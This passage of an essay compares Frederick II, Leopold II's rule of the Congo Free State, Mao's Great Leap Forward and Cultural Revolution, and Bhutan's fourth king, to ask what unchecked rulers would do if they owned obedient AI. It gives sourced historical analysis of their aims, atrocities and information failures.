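The partition of Poland in 1772 is harder to excuse. Prussia, Russia and Austria each took part of the country, which had not attacked Prussia and was too weak to do so. Frederick's share, most of West Prussia, joined his eastern territory to the rest of his kingdom. He gained it without a battle, so it brought him little glory, but by then he seems to have cared more about gaining land safely than about being seen to win it.

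### Did power change him?

On one reading, power changed what Frederick wanted. As a philosophical young man he condemned conquest, but within seven months of becoming king he was a conqueror. The dates fit this reading, as does his letter about being seduced by fame.

Frederick's earlier ambitions weaken this reading. Meinecke dates his first plans for enlarging Prussia to 1731, when he was 19. They already included West Prussia, which he acquired 41 years later. When his father was seriously ill in 1734 and 1735, Frederick secretly told the French ambassador that he could be a second Gustavus Adolphus or Charles XII for France, referring to two Swedish kings famous for their wars. He seems to have begun studying philosophy seriously only after his father's recovery ended his hopes of an early reign.

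Around the turn of 1738, Frederick wrote the *Considérations*, a political essay on the state of Europe. Most of it is a detached account of how great monarchies always try to expand, with hints at the opportunities that would follow the death of Charles VI. At the end he suddenly condemned such expansion as resting on false principles. He wrote that it was shameful to lose territory and criminal robbery to conquer land to which one had no legitimate right. This left an exception for land to which a ruler did have a legitimate right, and he used that exception in 1740. His upbringing also encouraged conquest. His father had built the army and brought him up to command it, and like other European princes he learned early to admire military success.

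I find this evidence more persuasive about Frederick's aims than about his sincerity. Meinecke knew what came next, and anyone who searches a conqueror's youth will find some dreams of conquest. Many princes who never started a major war probably had them too. The early plans also don't show that Frederick was lying in the *Anti-Machiavel*. Koumar (2023), reviewing *Frederick the Great's Philosophical Writings*, points out that he was still citing the manuscript version decades later. That would be odd if he thought of it as a youthful trick. He may well have believed both that conquest was wrong and that Prussia's claims were an exception. Becoming king gave him the means to act on an ambition he already had, and a strong incentive to think his claims were valid.

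### What a careful reader could have forecast in mid-1740

A reader in June or July could have predicted religious toleration and milder justice with some confidence, since Frederick had started on both. The reader could also reasonably have expected him to govern in person and work hard at it.

Frederick was also likely to go to war, and one hardly needed to read him to predict it. Europe's major powers still fought one another often, and the new king had a full treasury and an excellent army that he was already enlarging. The exceptions in his last chapter should have made a reader more confident of this prediction, because a prince who intended to fight only in self-defence would hardly have needed to defend wars over disputed claims.

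Predicting the invasion of Silesia was much harder. The emperor was still alive, and Prussia's most pressing territorial claim was to Jülich-Berg, on the other side of Germany. Frederick had written the *Considérations* to support that claim, but the essay remained unpublished during his lifetime. The *Anti-Machiavel* was not yet on sale by midsummer, so hardly anyone outside his circle could have examined its exceptions. The French government had an advantage because its ambassador had heard Frederick's offers of 1734 and 1735.

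Voltaire had the manuscript and years of private letters, and he still expected a peaceful reign. He had coached Frederick in the ideas he was pleased to find in him, and he took the June reforms as confirmation. But Frederick gave up almost nothing by making those reforms, and all of them were compatible with wanting Silesia. Someone vetting the future owner of an obedient AI could be similarly misled by a sincere statement of principles and a few generous early acts. It would be more informative to ask which exceptions the person allows, who decides when they apply, and what the person wanted before anyone was likely to hold them to it.

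When the book appeared, the duc de Luynes, a French courtier, observed that a prince who publishes such wise principles makes a kind of commitment to the public that is very hard to fulfil completely. The commitment did not protect Silesia, but it had some value. In 1784 the philosopher Immanuel Kant and the jurist Ernst Ferdinand Klein both used Frederick's own writings to argue that he and other rulers should leave thought and the press free. Their argument depended on the king caring about his reputation as a philosopher. Frederick died in 1786, and two years later his successor greatly extended censorship.

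## Leopold II: one king under law in Belgium and without limits in the Congo

Frederick II can be compared before and after he took power, but Leopold II of Belgium held limited and nearly unlimited power at the same time. For that reason, his case has come up in the 2026 debate about obedient AI. He was Belgium's constitutional king from 1865 until his death in 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he was also the sole sovereign of the Congo Free State (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), a territory more than 75 times the size of Belgium that he never visited.

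### What he could do alone

The Belgian king had more power than most constitutional monarchs. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) reports that he could appoint and dismiss ministers, dissolve parliament, and delay a bill indefinitely by not signing it. Leopold twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked. But he needed parliament to pass a law or raise a tax, and he openly regretted the constitution's limits on his power.

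In the Congo, Leopold ruled by decree, with no parliament or voters to consider. The Belgian chambers had allowed him in April 1885 to become head of the new state, on the understanding that it and Belgium would share only a king. This suited politicians who thought colonies expensive and risky, but it left them with no say in how he ran the Congo. He had promised the other powers by treaty that he would allow free trade and care for the inhabitants' welfare, and for almost twenty years nobody made him keep either promise. His main difficulty at first was a shortage of money.

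### Land, quotas and hostages

Leopold began with a decree in July 1885 that gave the state all "vacant" land. In 1891 and 1892, he also claimed the raw materials on that land to raise revenue (Lowes and Montero 2021, *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*). Officials generally counted land as occupied only if people had built a village or planted crops on it, so nearly all the forest belonged to the state. Anyone who gathered its products could be prosecuted for theft.

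The pneumatic tyre, invented around 1890, then created a huge demand for rubber, which grew wild in the Congo. The state had too few staff to collect it, so Leopold granted large areas to private companies. The two biggest rubber concessions, Abir and Anversoise, date from 1892. The state usually took about half the shares in such companies. Leopold also set aside for himself the Crown Domain, a region about eight times the size of Belgium.

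The companies and the state made people collect rubber as a tax, on the grounds that they had no money to pay taxes. A typical quota was about 4 kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. As the vines near the villages ran out, men in one district were spending about 10 days of every 14 in the forest. A 1903 law limited the tax to 40 hours of work a month, or five eight-hour days. Ten days in 14 is more than 20 days a month, over four times the limit.

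Armed men enforced the quotas. Lowes and Montero describe company posts with one or two European agents, 25 to 80 guards with rifles, and 65 to 100 armed sentries in the surrounding villages. The companies preferred sentries from other parts of the Congo because they would be more willing to use violence, and paid their European agents according to how much rubber came in. When a village fell short, sentries whipped or killed people, or held the men's wives hostage. In July 1902, the prisons around one post held 44 village chiefs.

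If people resisted, the companies could call in the Force Publique, the state's army, which burned villages and massacred their inhabitants. Officers often required soldiers to bring back a human hand for every bullet fired, to prove they had not wasted the bullet. Soldiers usually cut the hands from corpses, but sometimes from living people.

### Two investigations

The journalist E. D. Morel worked out part of this from trade figures. Ships brought rubber to Belgium and took back little except weapons, so the people collecting the rubber were getting almost nothing for it. In 1903 the British consul Roger Casement travelled up the Congo River to investigate. Casement (1904) wrote in *Report of the British Consul, Roger Casement* that the district of Lukolela had 5,000 people when he saw it in 1887 and fewer than 600 in 1903. A company sentry openly told Casement that he was holding eleven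 women until their husbands brought in enough rubber. Casement also met a boy of 11 or 12 whose right hand had been cut off at the wrist.

Leopold responded in July 1904 by appointing a commission of inquiry. He chose its three members, one of whom presided over the Congo's own appeal court. They spent four and a half months in the country and heard hundreds of witnesses. The Free State's official bulletin printed the report by Janssens, Nisco and colleagues (1905), and Macalpine soon published an English summary, *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry*. Macalpine, who chaired a Baptist missionary committee, added critical notes but kept them separate from the summary.

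The commissioners praised the railway, the courts and the end of the Arab slave trade, and they thought forced labour was justified in principle. But they confirmed the floggings, the hostage-taking and the killings by sentries. These findings are hard to dismiss because the commissioners had strong reasons to be lenient. A document from Abir's own director showed that local people had killed or wounded 142 of the company's sentries in seven months of 1905, which suggests how much violence the sentries had provoked.

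The first commission recommended abolishing the sentries and taking away the companies' right to use force. Leopold's officials proposed a second commission to study its recommendations. Leopold kept the Congo until 1908, when foreign and domestic pressure forced him to hand it over to Belgium.

### How many people were lost

Estimates of the fall in population range from 1.2 million to 10 million. Lowes and Montero cite the highest figure, about half the population. That figure covers 1880 to 1920, and Leopold ruled the Congo for only 23 of those years.

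Nobody counted the Congo's population in 1885. Sanderson, in *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, estimates it by working backwards from 1955. Over 70 years, an error of half a percentage point in the assumed annual growth rate would make the starting figure wrong by 30 to 40 percent. Some local counts show terrible losses. Macalpine cites 14 villages near Lake Tumba that fell from 12,320 people in 1893 to 1,610 in 1903. But observers mostly counted villages along the rivers, where the state's demands fell early and heavily, and some of the missing people had fled to French territory. Applying such losses to the whole country would probably exaggerate the total.

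The causes of the population decline are also disputed. The commissioners mainly blamed smallpox and sleeping sickness, while the missionaries replied that in many places the decline began before sleeping sickness arrived. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo*, argues that the main cause was a fall in births, because disease had made many people infertile. Disease very likely reduced the population far more than direct killing did. But the regime also made disease worse. Men who were away collecting rubber could not clear fields, hungry people fell ill more easily, and soldiers carried infections from place to place. The losses from disease therefore can't simply be excluded from those the regime caused. Historians still disagree about whether to call what happened genocide, as Kiernan notes in *The Crime of the Congo* (2023).

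### Where the money went

Leopold had put much of his own fortune into the Congo and came close to bankruptcy before income from rubber rescued him. The state's income from its lands rose from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to more than 18 million in 1901.

The Crown Domain published no accounts. Félicien Cattier, a professor in Brussels, estimated that it brought in at least 70 million francs over ten years. Macalpine reports that Cattier checked property records in only two districts and found purchases worth more than 18 million. Other money went to the royal palace at Laeken, which would cost 30 million when complete, and to a triumphal arch in Brussels celebrating fifty years of Belgian independence. The palace and the traced purchases come to about 48 million. In 1900 Leopold offered much of his property to the Belgian nation, on condition that the nation never sell it.

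Leopold could spend the Crown Domain's revenue as he liked, unlike the taxes that Louis XIV raised for his wars. Leopold spent a great deal of it on land and monuments.

His territorial ambitions grew too. He already had one of the largest colonies in Africa, yet he paid for expensive expeditions towards the Nile. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, sees the venture as essentially political and thinks other historians have overemphasized his personal greed. The arch and the gift to the nation fit that view. Leopold may well have thought he was being generous to Belgians, but he spent almost nothing on the welfare of the Congolese.

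### What he had said beforehand

In 1876 Leopold invited explorers and geographers to Brussels and founded the International African Association. He presented it as a scientific and humanitarian body that would explore central Africa and help end the slave trade.

He had wanted a colony for at least sixteen years by then. In 1860, as crown prince, he gave the finance minister a paperweight inscribed "Belgium needs a colony". In private he pointed to the profits of the Dutch East Indies, where the government had made Javanese farmers grow crops for export. He considered Abyssinia, Egypt and Argentina. The year after the conference he wrote to an envoy that he did not want to miss a slice of "this magnificent African cake".

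Anyone who knew both sides of this could have predicted a colony run for profit, and probably one that used forced labour. Some Belgian politicians knew much of this, since Leopold had been pressing them for years. The British, French and German governments knew less and were not very curious. Lowes and Montero explain that these governments accepted Leopold's claim largely to avoid a conflict with one another. The scale of what followed was much harder to foresee, because it depended on the demand for tyres.

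Leopold did keep one of his promises when his army ended the Arab slave trade in the eastern Congo. But the Arab traders were also his rivals for ivory and territory, and Roes notes that the army filled its ranks with the slaves it "liberated". Frederick's religious toleration had likewise required him to give up little power.

### Was it the limits or the man?

Bueno de Mesquita regards Leopold as a nearly perfect natural experiment. His theory starts from the size of a ruler's winning coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in office. Suppose a ruler has 10 million francs to spend on keeping supporters loyal. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each 10,000 francs. If he needs a million, each would get only 10 francs, so he would do better to build roads and schools that they can all use. The theory therefore predicts that rulers will adopt good policies when the coalition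 is large and plunder when it is small.

How Leopold governed seems to have depended on whose support he needed. In the Congo he needed only the support of his agents and soldiers, and he let them grow rich. In Belgium he backed a large public works programme in 1886 and an 1889 law that barred children under 12 from employment. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the Congo shows the real Leopold, because there he could choose how to govern.

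The Belgian half of the argument is weaker than it looks. At the start of the reign, about 137,000 of nearly 6 million people could vote. That was 2.3 percent, a large share for the time but still a small electorate. Bueno de Mesquita also credits Leopold with compulsory primary schooling, which Belgium introduced only in 1914, after his death. He cites a regression as evidence that Leopold sped up the growth of energy use, but its published coefficients imply that energy use grew about half as fast during his reign as in other years. Leopold was probably a less impressive king of Belgium than Bueno de Mesquita claims. Still, no one in Belgium took hostages to make people work harder, as Leopold's agents did in the Congo.

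Since one man ruled both countries, his character can't by itself explain the difference. But the countries differed in much more than their constitutions, and racism is the obvious rival explanation. A king who cared about Belgians and despised Africans might have treated them this differently even with equal power over both. Bueno de Mesquita responds by pointing to Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997 and also plundered it and killed many of its people. Mobutu's rule shows that an unchecked ruler can plunder and kill without racism, but not that racism made no difference to Leopold. The commissioners' belief that Africans were naturally idle, and that compulsion would do them good, made forced labour easier to defend.

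Distance only partly explains Leopold's conduct. It kept him from seeing what his agents did. The state had only one representative in all of Abir's territory, a police commander who never reported any of the company's crimes. But by the end of 1905 Leopold had both Casement's report and that of his own commission, and he still held on to the Congo. Debt is also only a partial explanation. Roes shows that a state with little capital, which could not at first tax imports, had strong reasons to rely on forced labour. That helps explain how the system began, but the system continued after revenue had risen more than a hundredfold.

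The profits from rubber explain more. Collecting wild rubber took almost no investment or training, so nearly the whole cost was labour, and force made labour cheap. France had an elected parliament, yet it also handed much of its neighbouring colony to concession companies. The French parliament did little for the colony's people because they had no vote in its elections. Belgium's parliament improved conditions in the Congo after 1908, but forced labour continued under its rule.

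Lowes and Montero compare villages just inside and just outside the Abir and Anversoise concessions, which is a cleaner comparison than the one between Belgium and the Congo. The concession borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so the villages were otherwise much alike. Both sides had the same distant king and the same racist officials. A century later, people from inside the borders are still less educated, poorer and less healthy. The concessions therefore did harm that racism and distance alone can't account for, though we can't infer Leopold's motives from this.

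Character can still matter. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that a few autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, have used their freedom for the public good. Leopold's character seems to have mattered more in the Congo, where he ruled without limits, than in Belgium. This agrees with the finding that a European monarch's ability made little difference under a strong parliament.

### If he had needed nobody's labour

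Most of the violence in the Congo was meant to make people work. Leopold reportedly called cutting off hands idiotic, because hands were the one thing he needed there. A ruler with machines to do the work would have no use for rubber quotas or hostages, and would be less likely to run into debt. He might also get accurate reports from the machines about distant places, if he wanted them.

Racism or indifference would remain, as would the absence of limits, and the ruler might still want the land. Leopold needed the people who lived there to stay alive and within reach, at least in principle, but a ruler who wanted only the forest could see them as only an obstacle.

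Such a ruler would also need hardly any supporters. He would not have to enrich a Force Publique or please an electorate, so he could spend almost all the revenue as he chose. Bueno de Mesquita's theory gives little basis for predicting how he would spend it, though Bueno de Mesquita warns that few autocrats have been civic-minded.

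## Mao Zedong: ideological goals and false information

Leopold II had two detailed reports on what his agents were doing in the Congo, and he kept control of the Congo anyway. It is harder to say how much Mao Zedong knew. Mao led China from the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 until he died in 1976. His Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, led to the deadliest famine in history, though he almost certainly did not want a famine. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, a decade of persecution and disorder, much of which he wanted.

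### Comforts and projects

Mao lived comfortably, though without much elegance. He had a home in the former imperial gardens in Beijing, a swimming pool, a private train and the use of villas in the provinces, but he wore patched clothes and liked fatty pork. His doctor, Li Zhisui, later described dances with young women whom the staff chose for Mao, though other staff members disputed parts of that account. At a party conference in July 1959, when many villages had already gone hungry, Mao joked that he had not grown fat in a day and a night.

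These comforts cost very little compared with his projects. In the same speech, *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, Mao (1959) said that 90 million people had gone "into battle" in his steel campaign. Building villas for him could not have used that much labour. His spending on comfort levelled off early, as Louis XIV's did.

Mao's wish to remake society kept growing. In less than a decade he moved China's peasants from private farms to collectives and then to communes, and in 1966 he set out to change their culture and beliefs. He would have seen all this as something he did for others. He also increasingly wanted personal supremacy. The Standing Committee, a group of about seven leaders, made nearly all decisions about grain. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six a year to strengthen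 his position. He probably saw little difference between the revolution's success and his control of it.

### How the Leap became a famine

According to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*, Mao wanted to outproduce Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union did. Officials in Henan province began merging collectives into much larger "people's communes" in April 1958. Mao admitted that December, in *Speech At The Sixth Plenum Of The Eighth Central Committee* (1958), that the leaders in Beijing had not found out until August. The leaders then spread the idea quickly. When a reporter asked Mao whether communes were good, he said they were, and a newspaper printed his answer. By November, about 26,000 communes held nearly all of the farm population. Peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not legally store grain at home or move elsewhere to find food.

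Mao also raised the steel target from 6 million tons to 10.7 million. Much of the work was done in small home-made furnaces, and it took labour away from the fields. The planners had stopped estimating how much coal, iron and transport the campaign would need. "Coal and iron cannot walk by themselves," Mao admitted a year later, adding that he had not foreseen the problem.

Local officials were reporting greatly exaggerated harvests. According to the historian Bevin Alexander's *The Great Famine*, the party's central committee put the 1958 grain harvest at 375 million tons, twice the 185 million of 1957. Later figures show that output per person had hardly changed. In 1959 it fell by about 15 percent, partly because of bad weather and partly because of the Great Leap Forward.

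The state collected its share of the grain each autumn to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and fill its reserves. In 1959–60 it took 39.7 percent of the crop and kept a record 28 percent after returning some to the countryside, according to Bernstein's (2013) review of Zhou Xun's *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of party documents. Officials who had reported grain that did not exist now had to deliver it, so they searched for hidden stores and tortured people who could not produce any. One commune secretary declared that any official who refused to join the beatings was a "rightist", meaning an enemy of the party's policies. History Today's *Looking Back on Mao's Great Leap Forward* describes how local officials closed the canteens to people who could not work, so the sick were often the first to lose their food.

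The communal kitchens ran out of grain in early 1960. The national death rate rose from 10.8 per thousand in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960. That year, the rate was 68.6 in Anhui province and 12.3 in Shaanxi.

Most serious estimates of the famine's death toll lie between 16.5 million and 45 million. Garnaut (2014), in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, traces much of the range to the sources researchers used. Demographers working from official figures mostly arrived at 27 to 30 million, while the journalist Yang Jisheng, who also used internal party investigations, accepted 36 million. Sun Jingxian, a mathematics professor, has argued since 2009 that the huge toll is a rumour. He puts deaths from malnutrition below 2.5 million and thinks that living people disappeared from the household registers when they migrated. But one of his allies pointed out that the 1964 census found fewer people over 65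 than the 1953 census, which is very hard to explain without a great many deaths.

### Fixed quotas and ambitious officials

Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state took its share in 1959, the countryside still had 2,329 calories of food per person per day. They put the need at 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy children, or 804 for bare survival. The 804 figure looks low for people who had to live on it for months, but the available food exceeded even the higher figure. If the average was sufficient and people still starved, some places must have had far too little.

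The places that suffered most were the ones that grew the most grain per person. Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state set its quotas. It fixed them in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. It did not lower the quotas when the harvest fell.

In the paper's example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. The government expects a normal harvest four years in five and fixes its quotas so that all three get the same amount on average.

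| Tons of food (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat after a poor harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The poor harvest totals 336 tons, more than the 300 needed to feed everyone. Shared equally, it would give each region 112 tons, but the most productive region starves.

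To test whether inflexible grain quotas contributed to the famine, Meng and colleagues estimated how much grain the government would have expected from each province in each year from 1954 to 1964, and compared that with the harvest. They reconstructed the harvests from weather, land and population because provincial output figures from the Leap are unreliable. Death rates rose where the harvest fell short of the expected figure. They found the same pattern among counties when they used the 1990 census to see where unusually few people born around the famine had survived. They estimate that inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. Their sample of 19 provinces leaves out Sichuan and Guizhou, where the 1960 death rates were above 50 per thousand, so the national share could be rather different.

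Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, offered another explanation, the ambition of provincial leaders. Some were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were only alternates. Full members had little hope of rising further because the Politburo above them had about 20 members, mostly veterans of the revolution (Farley, 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*). Alternates could still become full members, which brought much more status and privilege. Kung and Chen found that provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3 percent higher than those under full members, and about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. They attributed nearly 17 percent of the excess death rate to political rank.

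These figures are no longer safe to rely on. The *American Political Science Review*'s *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members. The difference in procurement between these two groups was three times the average difference. This design is better, but Kung also co-wrote the original article, so independent confirmation would be worth more. Ambition plausibly made officials harsher, but nobody has established how many deaths it caused.

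### Lushan

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, and many of them expected Mao to moderate the Leap. He had already retreated on some points that spring. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had seen signs of hunger in the countryside. Peng (1959) set out the Leap's failings in a private letter to Mao, who circulated it among the other leaders and then denounced Peng.

In his speech of 23 July, Mao admitted that the main responsibility for 1958 and 1959 was his, and rejected the idea that nobody could contradict the chairman. But he also made light of the complaints, as if they were about vegetables, soap and hair-grips, and warned that some critics were only "thirty kilometres away from the rightists". He threatened that if the government deserved to fall, he would go to the countryside and lead the peasants against it, and that if the army would not follow him, he would raise another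 one.

Mao argued for suppressing bad news even when it was true. He said that China had about 700,000 production brigades, and that if the newspapers printed one mistake from each, people would lose heart and the state would collapse.

Peng lost his post. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, who also lost his position after the meeting, recalls in *No Dissent* that nobody dared to defend the critics. The party began a new campaign against rightists, and in 1961 it emerged that 70 percent of the 3.65 million officials it had labelled as rightists did not deserve the label.

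In January 1962 Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, conceded to a large party conference that quite a few of the specific points in Peng's letter were correct. *More Edited Records* (Schoenhals and Stone, 1990) translates the passage, which the party left out of Liu's selected works. Liu said that Peng's offence, regardless of the letter's accuracy, was leading a faction and plotting with foreigners to seize the party, and that other people who had made the same criticisms had been entitled to make them. Mao interrupted to agree. Schoenhals and Stone find little support for the charges, but Mao may have believed them. Peng commanded an army and had recently visited Moscow, so Mao had some reason to see him as a rival as well as an adviser.

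### Did Mao lack information or reject it?

Mao received a lot of bad information. Local officials intercepted letters about starvation, including some addressed to him, and punished the writers. According to an account from San José State University, officials misled him even when he visited his home town. In October 1960 he received a report that more than a million people had died in Xinyang, a single prefecture in Henan. The report shocked him, and he ordered investigations nationwide.

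But Mao had known enough to be careful. In 1957 he warned the party not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain from the peasants. In October 1958 reports that 40,000 people had starved in Yunnan worried him. Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) shows that he condemned officials later that autumn for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food, and recognised that they did it for fear of being called rightists. After Lushan he revived the policies and the fear. He expressed concern about deaths again in spring 1960, but put too little pressure on officials to stop them. Bernstein calls this wilful, and the timing supports him. Peng's letter arrived some three months before the state began collecting the 1959 harvest, and most of the deaths came after that.

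A harsher reading relies on Mao's remarks at a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959. He said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain, and that it was "better to let half the people die" so that the others could eat their fill. In the International Herald Tribune's *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (2010), the historian Frank Dikötter blames the famine directly on Mao's policies, and he and others take the Shanghai remarks as evidence that Mao accepted mass death. Bernstein thinks the second remark was hyperbole, since Mao also spoke casually about losing half of humanity in a nuclear war, and soon after the meeting he was worrying about 25 million people at risk of starvation. Some historians think the "people" were industrial projects competing for scarce materials. Mao's previous sentence, which warns against spreading resources evenly, fits that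 interpretation, and the Wilson Center's *Mao Zedong's Interjections at the March 26, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai* (1959) confirms that the discussion covered industry. The remark about a third of the grain is harder to defend, because in it Mao treats rebellion as the limit on what the state could take and barely considers hunger.

Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, used county records to argue against placing responsibility squarely on Mao and the central leadership, though Bramall accepts that their zeal added significantly to the deaths and that weather mattered little. Mao seems not to have known how many people were dying, but his ignorance was partly his own doing. The purges of 1957 had removed many of the people who could have estimated the harvest, and after Lushan it was dangerous for officials to report hunger because doing so meant taking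 Peng's side.

### An upheaval he wanted

The Lushan conference was clearly connected to the Cultural Revolution, which began seven years later. Liu Shaoqi had led much of the retreat from the Great Leap Forward, and in 1966 he became Mao's main target. Li Rui thinks Lushan led inevitably to the Cultural Revolution, but that is a strong claim given the years between them.

Mao said the party was sheltering people who wanted to restore capitalism. He encouraged students to attack officials and teachers, wrote a poster calling on them to "bombard the headquarters", and reviewed huge crowds of these students, known as Red Guards, in Beijing. The authorities ordered the police not to interfere. Liu Shaoqi died in custody in 1969, and Peng Dehuai, whom Red Guards had beaten, died in custody in 1974. Many estimates of the total deaths in the Cultural Revolution fall between one and two million.

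Mao didn't plan everything that happened in the Cultural Revolution. In October 1966 he told colleagues that he had not expected the posters and the Red Guards to cause so much trouble, and in 1968 he used the army to bring the students under control. But the purpose of the campaign was to humiliate officials and bring down his rivals. Mao could have learned from bad news during the Great Leap Forward that his policy was failing, whereas news that students had dragged a provincial secretary onto a stage was a sign that the Cultural Revolution was working.

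### What good advice would have changed

Honest and competent advisers could probably have prevented a large part of the famine. With current harvest figures, the state could have lowered its quotas where crops had failed. If the estimate by Meng and colleagues holds for the whole country, that would have saved between 5 and 19 million people, depending on which death toll is right. The state also had grain reserves, and it used up 30 million tons of them in ending the famine in 1961, enough to feed more than 150 million people for a year at the higher of the two calorie levels. Advisers could have told Mao to release this grain sooner and warned him that the steel campaign lacked transport and was taking workers from the harvest.

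Truthful advisers could have helped only if Mao had listened to them. He purged Peng Dehuai in 1959 for criticizing the Great Leap Forward, which is some evidence against the claim that a truthful AI adviser would remove most of the harms of dictatorship. However, an adviser with no army and no ambitions might have alarmed Mao less.

Other harms of the Leap came from Mao's goals rather than from a mistake. He meant to abolish private farming and break the officials who resisted him, and better information would have helped him do both. It could also have helped him carry out the policy he described in Shanghai. A capable and obedient adviser could have told him how much grain each province would give up without a revolt.

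In the Cultural Revolution, good advice would mostly have made the persecution more efficient. Mao's agents could have found his opponents sooner and left fewer of them in office. Fewer people might have been killed at random, and the railways and factories might have kept running. Some people who died in fights between rival groups of Red Guards would have lived, but Liu and Peng probably would not have survived.

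### What people could have seen before 1949

Mao's early writings clearly foreshadowed the campaigns. In his 1927 report on the peasant movement in Hunan, he approved of peasants parading landlords in tall paper hats and wrote that a period of terror in the countryside was necessary. Red Guards put the same kind of hats on party officials forty years later.

Mao's conduct at Yan'an, the Communists' wartime base in north-western China, was also a warning. In the Rectification Movement of 1942–44, party members had to study Mao's writings and criticise themselves, and investigators forced thousands of people to confess falsely to spying. Mao eventually stopped the investigators and apologised. In 1942 the writer Wang Shiwei complained that senior officials at Yan'an had better food and clothing than everyone else. The party denounced and imprisoned him, and killed him in 1947. His case was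 an early sign of what could happen to critics such as Peng Dehuai.

Mao's subordinates had also learned that guessing what he wanted was risky. *Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?* (Torigian, 2026), an essay in the China Books Review, describes how Peng Zhen (no relation to the defence minister) went to Manchuria with other leaders during the civil war of the 1940s. He thought Mao wanted an aggressive attack, so he pressed for one over the other leaders' objections. When Mao decided on caution, Peng Zhen took the blame and lost his post.

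The famine was much harder to foresee. In 1930 Mao had written that anyone who had not investigated a problem had no right to speak about it, and at Yan'an he sometimes followed this rule. By the party's account, lightning killed a local official in 1941, and a peasant said it was a pity that it had missed Mao. Mao asked why the man was so angry, found that the grain tax was too heavy, and had it cut by about a fifth. Enemy forces were blockading the base at the time, and he needed the peasants' support. By 1959 the peasants had nobody else to turn to, so he had less reason to listen to them.

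## Two modern absolute monarchs: Bhutan's fourth king and Mohammed bin Salman

Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, and Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia, received power from their fathers while they were young, whereas Mao Zedong fought for more than twenty years to win it. Both set out to modernise a conservative, religious country from above. The king's government drove out about a sixth of the population in the early 1990s, but he eventually gave up nearly all his power. The crown prince gathered more power than any Saudi ruler had held for decades. He used it to free women from some old restrictions, jail his critics and begin building a city that was meant to be 170 kilometres long.

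### How Bhutan's king gave up power

Bhutan is a small Buddhist country between India and China. Jigme Singye Wangchuck became its king in 1972, aged 16, when his father died suddenly. A decree of 1953 had given the monarchy absolute power, and in 1995 the chief justice still described the king as above the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He Takes His Job--and Basketball--Seriously* (1995). His father had tried to limit the throne in 1969 by introducing a rule that a two-thirds vote of no confidence in the National Assembly would force the king to abdicate. The assembly thought this far too radical and abolished it in 1973.

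The new king began with local government, setting up development committees in the districts and later in groups of villages. The first large change to central government, which Mathou (1999) describes in *Bhutan*, came in June 1998. A royal edict gave executive power to a cabinet of ministers whom the assembly would elect by secret ballot for five years. The ministers would take turns as chairman for a year each, and the king would no longer head the government. He also brought back his father's idea of a confidence vote.

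The king kept much of his power in 1998. He alone nominated the candidates for minister and decided which ministry each would run. The army still answered to him, and he remained responsible for national security. The assembly approved all six of his first nominees, with between 4 and 20 of about 140 members voting against each. Most members had not wanted the reform, because they thought elections would bring corruption and factions. They pleaded with the king to keep chairing the cabinet, but he refused and also turned down a suggestion that one of his relatives do it.

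In 2001 he ordered a committee to draft a constitution, which the government published in 2005. The draft legalised political parties and created an elected parliament. It required the king to retire at 65, and to abdicate if he wilfully broke the constitution. In December 2005 he told a crowd of 8,000 herders, monks, farmers and students in a remote village that he would step down in 2008. AFP's *Bhutan stunned by king's decision to abdicate* (2005) quotes a hotelier who wept at the news, and describes people joining monks in special prayers for the country.

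Bhutan's fourth king abdicated two years early, in December 2006, when he was 51. He explained in a statement that the crown prince still had much to learn about ruling, according to Business Recorder's *Bhutan's king abdicates early, makes way for son* (2006). Bhutan elected its first parliament in 2007–08 and adopted the constitution in 2008. The public was reluctant to take part at first. According to Refworld's *Countries at the Crossroads 2007* (2007), about 400,000 people could vote, but only 180,897 had registered by the end of 2006, and 48 percent of those had filled in the form incorrectly.

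### Why he might have done it

*How to Reform a Traditional Buddhist Monarchy* (Mathou, 2008) presents the king as a reformer under no pressure from inside or outside the country. A research centre in Bhutan's capital published the essay, which is admiring throughout, so it should be read with some care. But the assembly's pleas and the public's dismay support the claim fairly well, at least for the Buddhist majority. The claim is less true of the south, where Nepali-speaking people had held mass demonstrations in 1990, and of the exiles in Nepal who were calling for democracy.

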